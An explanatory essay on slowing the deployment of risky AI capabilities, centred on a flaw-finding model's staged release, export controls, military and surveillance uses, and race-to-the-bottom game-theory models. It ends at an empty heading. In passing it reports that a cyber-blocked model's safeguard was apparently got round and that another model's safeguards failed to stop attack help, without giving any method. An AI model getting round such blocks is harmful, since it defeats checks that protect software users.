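# Slowing the deployment of risky AI capabilities and cooperating on standards, with military and surveillance uses as the main cases

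## What slowing deployment means, and who decides

In AI governance, deployment means making an AI capability available for use inside or outside the organisation that built it. It follows training, the computation that produces a model from data, and is a separate decision. Developers and governments slow deployment when they delay a capability they think is unsafe, limit who may have it, or decide not to deploy it. They usually face that decision while rivals are working on something similar, so the subject also includes cooperation on shared requirements that let competitors be careful together. Armed forces, intelligence services and police forces matter more here than most customers because they may reject an outsider's limits and can often keep their uses secret.

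Suppose a developer has just finished a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. A ministry asks for it at once, because hostile hackers are probing its networks, which run on old code, and the model could find the flaws first. The developer worries that wide use of the model would help the hackers too. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, faced a similar choice in April 2026. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some of them in every major operating system and web browser, and that the company did not plan to make the model generally available. Governments do ask for early access. In November the Australian outlet iTnews, in *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*, reported that Japan would ask American AI firms for it.

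### Four ways to hold back

The developer could have refused to train the model, but by the time the ministry calls, it is too late for that. Refusing would also have meant giving up more than the dangerous capability. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Limits Release of New AI Model Over Cyber Concerns* quotes a statement in which Anthropic described its model's hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. To avoid the hacking skill, the company would have had to forgo the improvement in programming too.

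The developer could also train the model and keep it, in which case the ministry would get nothing. This stops outsiders from misusing the model unless somebody steals it. But keeping a model is not quite the same as leaving it undeployed, because use inside the company that built it counts as deployment. Anthropic's staff, for example, spent weeks running Mythos Preview against other people's software before the public heard of it.

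Staged release lies between keeping a model and publishing it: the developer gives access to a few vetted users first and widens it as evidence of safety accumulates. Anthropic started with eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June, with *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it took in about 150 more. The ministry might get onto such a list. Someone has to draw the list up, though, and OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, objected to that within a week. AFP's *OpenAI announces restricted-access cybersecurity model* quotes the company's view that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's own scheme was a staged release all the same, only a wider one, with thousands of verified individuals in it. And short lists leak. A small group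 of unauthorised users in a private online forum got hold of Mythos in April, according to a Bloomberg explainer, The Straits Times' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and why was it blocked?*

The developer can also release the model but forbid certain uses in a policy or contract. This is called a usage restriction, and the developer may or may not enforce it with software. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic believed that within days the US government had learned of a way around the block. A contract with the ministry might let the model search only the ministry's own networks for flaws. But finding a flaw to fix it and finding one to exploit it involve the same work until the last step, and intelligence agencies already buy flaws that nobody else knows about, sometimes for millions of dollars. Unless the developer can monitor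 how the model is used, it has to trust the ministry to follow the contract.

Restraint means deliberately delaying, limiting or forgoing a deployment that the actor could carry out. A company that lacks the computers to serve a model is not showing restraint, and neither is one that obeys an order. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called this use of export controls unprecedented. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, so the restraint was the government's. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the Trump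 administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the administration had asked for this and that OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default. It is hard to classify OpenAI's decision as either restraint or obedience, because the request came from a government that had just shut down a competitor's product. Commerce ended its directive on 30 June, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert.

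### One model for the office, the targeting cell and the police

A general-purpose model is a single trained system that people direct with ordinary instructions instead of rebuilding it for each task. It can summarise a stack of documents, pull out names and dates, compare the documents with another stack and rank the results. The same model can do this on different data for different people to act on. An office might give it invoices, and a police force might give it number-plate readings, phone records and old case files. A targeting cell, the group of staff who propose what to strike, might give it intercepted messages and drone reports and get back a ranked list of places or people.

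In *AI Governance*, a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe gives the example of AI turning video of a pedestrian square into a record of who was where, when, and doing what. A town planner could use that record to place a crossing, and a secret police force could use it to find everyone who came to a demonstration. Dafoe classes AI with the steam engine and electricity as a general-purpose technology, which feeds into many processes and prompts further inventions. The peaceful and military applications of such technologies are hard to separate, which in his view makes arms control especially difficult. Inspectors know what a missile is for, but they learn very little from finding a language model on a defence ministry's servers.

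Dafoe also points out that training a new model often costs orders of magnitude more than running a copy of it. Once the model exists, serving one more customer adds little expense, so turning that customer away is almost a pure loss of income.

In July 2025 the Pentagon, the largest military customer, announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War.) The Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), quotes Anthropic's list of what the department and other security agencies use its models for: intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning, and cyber operations. These uses do not require building a model into a weapon.

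### Autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines it in almost the same words. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, explains that sensors trigger the strike when something matches a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place.

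The Pentagon directive distinguishes such weapons, which leave the human "out of the loop", from those with a human "on the loop", where an operator can monitor the weapon and halt an attack, and those with a human "in the loop", where the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" for all three, but a commander can meet that requirement by studying the situation and deciding to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. A promise to preserve human judgement is therefore weaker than a promise to keep a human in the loop.

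The ICRC's list of worrying military uses puts decision-support systems, which process large amounts of data to help people decide, and cyber operations in their own categories. Most of what Anthropic listed belongs in those two. The Congressional Research Service noted that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to run any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon. But the boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is less clear than the definitions suggest. The ICRC warns that people rely too heavily on these systems' output, and an officer who approves every target on a machine's list contributes little to the decision despite being in the loop.

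Mass surveillance means collecting or analysing data on large numbers of people without individual suspicion. Its legal scope is in dispute, and companies that refuse to support it set different limits. Anthropic would not allow the Pentagon to use its models for mass domestic surveillance, a limit that does not cover people in other countries. In 2025, after reports that the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200 had stored intercepted phone calls of much of the Palestinian population on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft executives told Israeli officials that the company did not facilitate the mass surveillance of civilians, without limiting this to any particular country.

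### Who can slow a deployment

The developer has the earliest and widest control. It decides whether to train a model, when to release it and who gets access. While the model runs on computers the developer can monitor, it can also block requests or cut off a customer. It loses most of this control when a customer holds a separate copy. Rivals also weaken its control. In a follow-up post of May 2026, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon, so one firm's refusal mainly delays access to such capabilities. How much the delay helps depends on other people, such as the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers. Anthropic estimated that it had by then reported 530 serious flaws to them, and they had patched 75.

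Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and storage, often stand between the developer and the user. Glasswing partners, for example, could use Mythos through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as directly from Anthropic. Providers can also withdraw their services. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services that the Israeli military's Unit 8200 had been using. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, wrote "We are a company" and said that Microsoft, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, takes the decision as proof that private firms hold "kill switches" over state surveillance. He also reports that Israeli military officials claimed the unit had backed up its data beforehand and lost no operational capability. If that is true,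 the surveillance programme continued without Microsoft's services.

A government customer can slow deployment by declining to buy a system, or by buying it and not fielding it. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to pass an approval process before the Pentagon deploys them. A customer can also push for wider use, as the Pentagon did when it asked its AI suppliers to permit "all lawful purposes", which led to a dispute with Anthropic over its answer. The government also regulates the firms that sell it models, and the Commerce Department used that power in June to halt two of Anthropic's products.

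Legislatures control public spending and pass laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress could write the directive's requirements into law, require notice when the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons or AI models, or deny funds for particular uses. Up to April 2026, Congress had mostly required information. The Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and must report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons the United States approves and deploys. Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

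Only a group of states can bind rival countries at the same time. But its rules cover only what its members accept, and each member has to enforce them on its own forces. ICRC (2026) has called on states to adopt binding prohibitions and restrictions on autonomous weapons, the subject of talks at the United Nations.

### Secrecy, authority and people outside the deal

A supplier cannot enforce its rules against uses it doesn't know about. Microsoft opened its review of Unit 8200 after *The Guardian* had published the story. The Pentagon has not disclosed all the ways it uses the models it buys. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the June directive against Anthropic reached the public only through the company's description of it. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of what a military system can do is also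 useful to an enemy, but it leaves the developer, the legislature and foreign governments to rely on leaks.

A contract that limits a model to lawful purposes also constrains a defence ministry less than a bank, because the ministry's own lawyers interpret the limit and the ministry can partly rewrite it. The Pentagon, for example, can amend Directive 3000.09 by itself, provided it informs Congress. Berger argues that courts are an uncertain remedy because in many democracies they defer to the executive on national security. The counterargument is that an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters. Berger takes this seriously, and asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to a surveillance programme on its cloud, must also worry about the same agency's copies of Word and Excel. He wants firms to publish clear policies in advance, and suggests that US lawmakers consider overseeing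 how firms use their discretion to restrict such uses.

The people harmed by a military or surveillance system are usually not party to any agreement about its use. Economists call an effect on outsiders an externality, and Dafoe would judge an institution partly by whether it legitimately represents those who bear the effect. Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls were stored on servers in the Netherlands were neither parties to Microsoft's contract nor voters in Israel. In an ordinary sale, a buyer who is unhappy with a bad product complains or leaves, but the buyer of a system that harms outsiders may be satisfied with it.

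Civilian uses can have any of these traits. A tool that finds software flaws can hurt a hospital that never bought it, and companies also keep secrets. In military and surveillance work, the traits tend to occur together, and each makes the others harder to correct. The people harmed often cannot learn what happened, and the agency that knows may also claim the authority to decide whether it was allowed.

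### Standards and verification

A standard is a shared, written requirement, voluntary or binding, that someone can check conduct against. Technical standards define a measurement. For example, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructed agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Procedural standards prescribe steps. The same order told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Breaking a legal standard brings a penalty. The order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing of new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose a licence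 on one company.

Technical tests, procedures and legal rules can fail in different ways. A test can measure the wrong thing, or a developer can tune a model to pass it. An organisation can complete every step of a procedure and learn nothing from it. Legal rules often rest on words such as "appropriate", which two honest lawyers can read differently. Some standards are also easier to check than others. It is easy to tell whether security researchers have waited the conventional 90 days before publishing a new software flaw, but "appropriate levels of human judgment" cannot be counted in the same way.

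Verification means checking whether a party keeps a commitment, using evidence that the party does not control. Much of what is now called outside checking depends on the permission of the party being checked. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview and found it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get access to the two companies' new models. This would be Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Tests before release also show only what a model can do. To learn how a ministry uses it, an inspector would need records of its use, which the ministry can withhold if the programme is classified.

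## Why competition to be first leads to early deployment

The developer of the flaw-finding model could spend three more months testing it before giving the ministry access. But if a rival sells the ministry a similar model in the second month, the developer loses the customer, and the danger it was worried about arises anyway from the rival's model. The rival's managers can reason the same way. Both companies may then deploy earlier than either thinks wise, even if each would have preferred that both wait.

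The pressure to deploy early comes from a first-mover advantage, a gain that goes to whoever deploys first and that later entrants cannot fully recover. For a company it might be a long government contract, and for a state a period of military superiority. How long such leads last in practice is a separate question that bears on whether to hold back. Race models, the mathematical models in which competitors trade safety for speed, assume this advantage and are used to calculate how much safety competitors will give up for it.

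### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a model that later papers build on. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

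A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, the winner's AI goes straight into use without a separate decision to deploy, so a low s amounts to deploying an AI that its makers have not made safe.

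Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. The leader would like to take full precautions. But if it chooses a safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing anything below s − Δ. By just overtaking, the laggard gets an AI that is safe with probability s − Δ (or a hair less), and that is what winning is worth to it. By staying behind, it gets the leader's AI, which is safe with probability s and worth 1 − e to the laggard if it is safe. Staying behind is at least as good when

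(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/e and no more, up to the maximum of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2. If e = 1, the leader can maintain safety of only s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If e = 0.4, it can maintain s = 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. To overtake a leader at s = 0.5, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would make its expected payoff just under 0.3 too. Staying behind is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

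The leader cannot simply decide to be more careful. Suppose that, at e = 0.4, it tried a safety level of 0.9. The laggard could win with a level just under 0.7, and would do so because staying behind would be worth only 0.54 to it. The leader would then have to cut its precautions to get back in front. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could lower their safety levels in small steps like these until they reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

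This leaves both teams worse off. At the equilibrium with e = 0.4, the leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the laggard 0.3. If both took full precautions, the leader would expect 1 and the laggard 0.6. But the laggard would break any unenforced promise to take full precautions, because cutting them to just under 0.8 would win it the race and raise its payoff to nearly 0.8.

In this model, a small lead is dangerous even if no team is naturally reckless. In May 2026, Anthropic expected that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, which would mean a small lead. Enmity between teams is easier to change than the size of a lead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects.

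The model also averages the risk over many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill usually decides the race and cutting corners adds little, so risk falls as μ rises. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster when all teams know each other's capabilities. With five teams, the chance is 67%, because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind. Adding teams can reduce the danger only when capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

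Knowing more about capabilities can also make a race more dangerous. In the same two-team race, the chance of disaster is 42% when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own and zero when no team knows even that. A team that doesn't know its own capability cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or merely make a likely win more dangerous. According to the paper's abstract, more information increases the danger, but the detailed results show that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low.

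### How decisive a lead is, and who knows about it

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning now rises gradually with its lead in the score, at a rate that depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness:

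chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 77% if m = 6 and 98% if m = 20. As m grows without limit, luck stops affecting who wins and the leader's safety level goes back to Δ/e. Emery-Xu and colleagues associate low values of m with new fields, where nobody yet knows which ideas will work, and high values with technologies that improve on an existing one.

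Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead is more likely to settle them, because giving up precautions then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know only their own capabilities, or no one's, risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided by luck.

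When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, because the laggard sees little chance of winning, but states that are close cut their precautions sharply. When capabilities are secret, the danger comes mainly from weak states, which suspect that they are behind and take risks, while strong states can be careful. Which arrangement is safer depends on how decisive the race is (m). In the main numerical example, with high enmity (e = 0.9), public knowledge is safer up to about m = 6 and more dangerous above that. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information holds for decisive races between hostile rivals, but often fails elsewhere.

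Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, while it had 40 itself. The Soviet Union was only slightly ahead in satellites when it publicly demonstrated its lead by launching Sputnik, also in 1957. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite programme only after Sputnik, and the United States launched its first satellite four months later.

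These cases illustrate the mechanisms but are weak evidence for the model. The paper offers one case for each combination of a large or small gap with public or secret capabilities, and the cases differ in many other ways. The number of missiles a country builds is also a poor measure of how carefully it builds them.

Their account of the atomic bomb bears more directly on safety. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it increased its spending enormously. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some worry remained when they carried out the first test in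 1945. Fear of a German bomb had driven much of the hurry, but Germany never built one.

States act on their beliefs about how decisive a race is, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can increase the danger. They also examine races in which the loser runs risky tests too. In these races, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. Such races resemble military AI, where both sides are likely to field systems, more closely than races in which only the winner's product can do harm.

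### Deploying now or waiting

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners on safety for a chance at an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

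In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a smaller lead always means less safety. The two results need not conflict, because the models give competitors different choices. But together they make it hard to say whether a government reduces risk by slowing a rival down. A hostile rival may give up if it is pushed far behind, but if it is only slightly behind, it may deploy a system it would otherwise have tested for longer.

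The draft also finds that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when each risk looks smaller. For example, if a powerful version of a weapon would cause a disaster in 40% of deployments, both sides might field a weaker version with a 5% risk. If engineers then halve the powerful version's risk to 20%, and this persuades both sides to switch to it, the risk of each deployment quadruples. Making the riskiest version safer has this drawback only if competitors are not already deploying it. A modest improvement in the reliability of autonomous weapons could therefore lead an army to field them sooner.

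### RAND's model of the race to AGI

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, models a single choice facing two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and gets a payoff A, while the other adopts the technology later and gets a payoff B.

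If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Acceleration by either country also does the same harm to both, through misuse, loss of control over the AI and conflict between great powers. Both countries know and agree on all these numbers.

A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, and being first rather than second is worth A − B. Accelerating therefore raises its expected payoff only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is larger than the shared cost. If A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the gain before subtracting the shared cost is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The table shows one country's expected payoff with a shared cost below 1.8 and with one above it.

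| This country | The other country | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 7 | 7 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 6 | 4 |

With a cost of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. It gets 7.8 instead of 7 if the other keeps to the baseline, and 6 instead of 4.2 if the other accelerates. So both accelerate and get 6, although both would have got 7 if they had kept to the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

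With a cost of 3, a country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, since 7 is more than 5.8. It still prefers to accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate, since 4 is more than 2.2. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are each stable once both countries expect it.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that if the United States and China both think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are effectively locked into racing. If both come to believe the risks are greater, cooperation becomes possible even if the technology has not changed, provided that each can check what the other is doing.

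The model is more pessimistic than it might be because it assumes that the first country to accelerate creates all of the shared risk and the second adds none. Mutual acceleration therefore remains stable however great that risk is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more risk than one. If the extra risk were large enough, a country would do better to stay careful even while its rival raced. They also note that latecomers may have advantages, and that hasty development could cause accidents, provoking a public backlash that slows the country that hurried.

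### Repeated play and slow detection

Competitors that deal with each other repeatedly can punish a broken promise. Suppose two companies agree to hold back a capability and reconsider every month. Each earns R = 3 a month while both keep the agreement, and P = 1 a month after it collapses. A company that secretly deploys while the other waits earns T = 5, and the one that waits earns nothing. If either company discovers cheating, it abandons the agreement for good, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger.

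Each company values a payoff next month at δ times the same payoff today. δ is close to 1 for a patient company and low for one that is impatient or expects the competition to end soon.

Keeping the agreement forever is worth R/(1 − δ). If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheat collects T in each of those rounds and P in every round afterwards, which is worth

[T(1 − δ^k) + Pδ^k] / (1 − δ).

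Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If cheating is detected after one round, cooperation needs a δ of at least 0.5. If it stays hidden for four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84. A company with a δ of 0.7 would keep the agreement in the first case and break it in the second, even though the payoffs are the same. Even a company with a δ of 0.9 would cheat if it expected to stay hidden for seven rounds.

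Fast detection matters more when the reward for cheating is larger. If that reward rises from 5 to 9, cooperation needs a discount factor (δ, the weight each side gives to the next round relative to the current one) of at least 0.75 if detection takes one round, and 0.93 if it takes four. Agreements on secret military systems are likely to face both problems, since the reward may be large and detection slow.

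The calculation assumes that the cheated company cannot detect the cheating from its own losses, and that its threat to abandon the agreement forever is believable. It also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues point out that if both sides knew, they would have no reason to cooperate in the final round. Knowing that, they would not cooperate in the round before it either, and so on back to the start.

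The arrival of AGI creates a related difficulty because it ends the game in RAND's model. In the repeated version, p is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and both countries earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. If p is high enough, and steady progress benefits both countries more than racing does, the threat of a grim trigger (ending cooperation permanently after one violation) can sustain cooperation. If p is low, AGI may arrive before any punishment does much harm. RAND keeps p fixed throughout a race, but comparing high and low values suggests that countries would find it easier to keep an agreement when AGI seemed distant than when it seemed close.

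### Harms that fall on the competitors, and harms that do not

None of these papers estimates its numbers from data on AI companies or armies, so the percentages illustrate the mechanisms and are not forecasts. Most of the models also have a single finish line, whereas companies release one AI system after another and an army can field a system in one unit before it equips the rest. Making a system safer does not always delay its deployment. A commander has little use for a weapon that fails unpredictably, so some of the testing that makes it safer also makes it more useful.

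For military and surveillance uses, the most important assumption is that a disaster harms every competitor. Emery-Xu and colleagues defend it with the example of igniting the atmosphere, which would be equally bad for all states. The assumption also fits some realistic dangers of military AI. If a warning system misidentifies an exercise as an attack and its government strikes first, both countries are at war. A cyberweapon that spreads beyond its target can reach the country that released it. Rivals who fear such accidents have a selfish reason to limit them together.

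When a targeting system picks out the wrong house, the people inside bear most of the harm. The army that made the mistake may lose support at home or abroad, but its enemy is not harmed and may even benefit from the outrage. The race models do not represent this kind of harm well, although it is one of the main objections to military AI.

They fit surveillance even less well. Suppose that acceleration in the table's example means deploying a surveillance system without safeguards, and that the people watched bear all the harm, so the shared cost to the competitors is zero. A competitor that accelerates alone now expects 8.8, compared with 7 if it holds back too, so the temptation is stronger than before. If both accelerate, each expects 7, the same as if both hold back. This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because the competitors gain nothing from mutual restraint. The people watched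 would gain a great deal from it, but the table does not include their losses.

The same thing happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the winner keeps its full prize whether or not the system harms other people, precautions slow it down and bring it no benefit, so both teams take none (s = 0). Abraham and colleagues mention, as a limitation of their model, a milder case in which one country can push the risks of AI onto others more easily than its rival can. A competitor like that may also affect how careful the others are. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, even a state that minds it a lot takes fewer precautions when its rival minds it less.

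With surveillance, it is also less clear who is racing whom. One country's police force loses little if another country's police adopt face recognition first. Suppliers competing for the same contract have more to lose. A supplier that refuses to support mass surveillance may lose the income to one that agrees, and the main victims are the people under surveillance rather than the suppliers or the agency that buys the system.

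The shared cost is above zero. A government that builds a database of a whole population's movements risks having foreign spies steal it, and companies can lose staff and customers over a surveillance contract. These risks give competitors some incentive to be careful, but much of it is to guard the data or keep the contract quiet, which does little for the people in the database. The pressure on Microsoft over Unit 8200 came from a newspaper, not from competition for cloud contracts.

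## Arguments for and against holding back

The race models leave open how long a lead lasts and what a competitor can do with it. Some people who favour early deployment argue that leads are too short for restraint to prevent anything. Others argue that restraint is dangerous because a lead can be decisive. These positions are hard to combine, because being first is rarely decisive if rivals catch up within months.

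### "Rivals will deploy anyway"

One argument against holding back is that it achieves little, because someone less careful will soon release the same capability. Governments make this argument about each other. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a state drops safety rules so that its companies can build the most capable systems first, and expects to impose rules later from a position of strength.

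From January to May 2026, the best open-weight AI models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. People can use closed models only through the developer's servers. The organisation compared the models using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Chinese models have trailed American ones by longer, an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI found that this lag ranged from four to 14 months.

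The leading AI companies overtake each other quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has lasted much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

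A model can be close to the leaders on average but far behind in the skill that makes a capability dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a longer exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

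AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, so they seemed to be catching up. But its comparison did not show whether they could match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By October the lag was six to seven months on a separate hacking index in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The American government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. It also trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, The Decoder reported, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Dangerous skills may therefore reach open-weight models without the protections that a closed developer can add.

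These lags run from one public release to another, so they are an imperfect guide to how long other developers would take to match a withheld model. Withholding a model might lengthen the lag, because developers sometimes train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and they cannot do this without access to the stronger model.

Even a seven-week lead leaves time for testing, such as the 30 days of government access in the June executive order. Repairing software takes longer. Under the industry's convention, which Anthropic follows, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if the patch comes first. If someone found a flaw on the first day and the maintainer patched it on day 75, the details would become public around day 120, about when an open-weight model four months behind might be able to find the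 flaw too.

Most repairs have taken longer than that. Five months into Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes, or 0.8% of the findings. Only 9.8% had reached a maintainer, because people still have to confirm each flaw and arrange the repair. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, Anthropic had less of a lead to use. But Epoch AI warns against confusing finding flaws with exploiting them, and a model could lead at only one of these.

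Large organisations seem to have made better use of the time. Anthropic's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic expanded the project in June. That month, notable organisations published about 1,550 serious vulnerabilities, more than three times the monthly record before the Mythos announcement (Epoch AI, 2026). Publishing a flaw does not fix every affected computer, though. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that critical infrastructure can run unpatched software for years or even decades.

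Patches can also help attackers. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users to build working attacks, for about $1,000 each. Delaying the release of a risky AI capability therefore helps organisations that install updates quickly much more than it helps hospitals with old equipment.

Others cite short leads as a reason against restraint, but Abiri treats them as a reason for it. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a state that abandons safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. Epoch AI paints a less dramatic picture, in which American companies have built every model at the frontier since 2023, but it also measures the lead in months. Short leads limit the case for both restraint and haste, because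 a state can neither keep a capability out of the world for long by holding back nor keep it to itself for long by rushing.

Delay helps people under surveillance much less than it helps software maintainers, who can use four months to repair a flaw. Someone in a police database has no comparable way to use the time. If one supplier refuses a contract and another accepts it seven weeks later, the people in the database gain only a seven-week delay. They benefit more only if other suppliers also refuse or the agency cannot find an equally good substitute.

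### "Hesitation loses wars"

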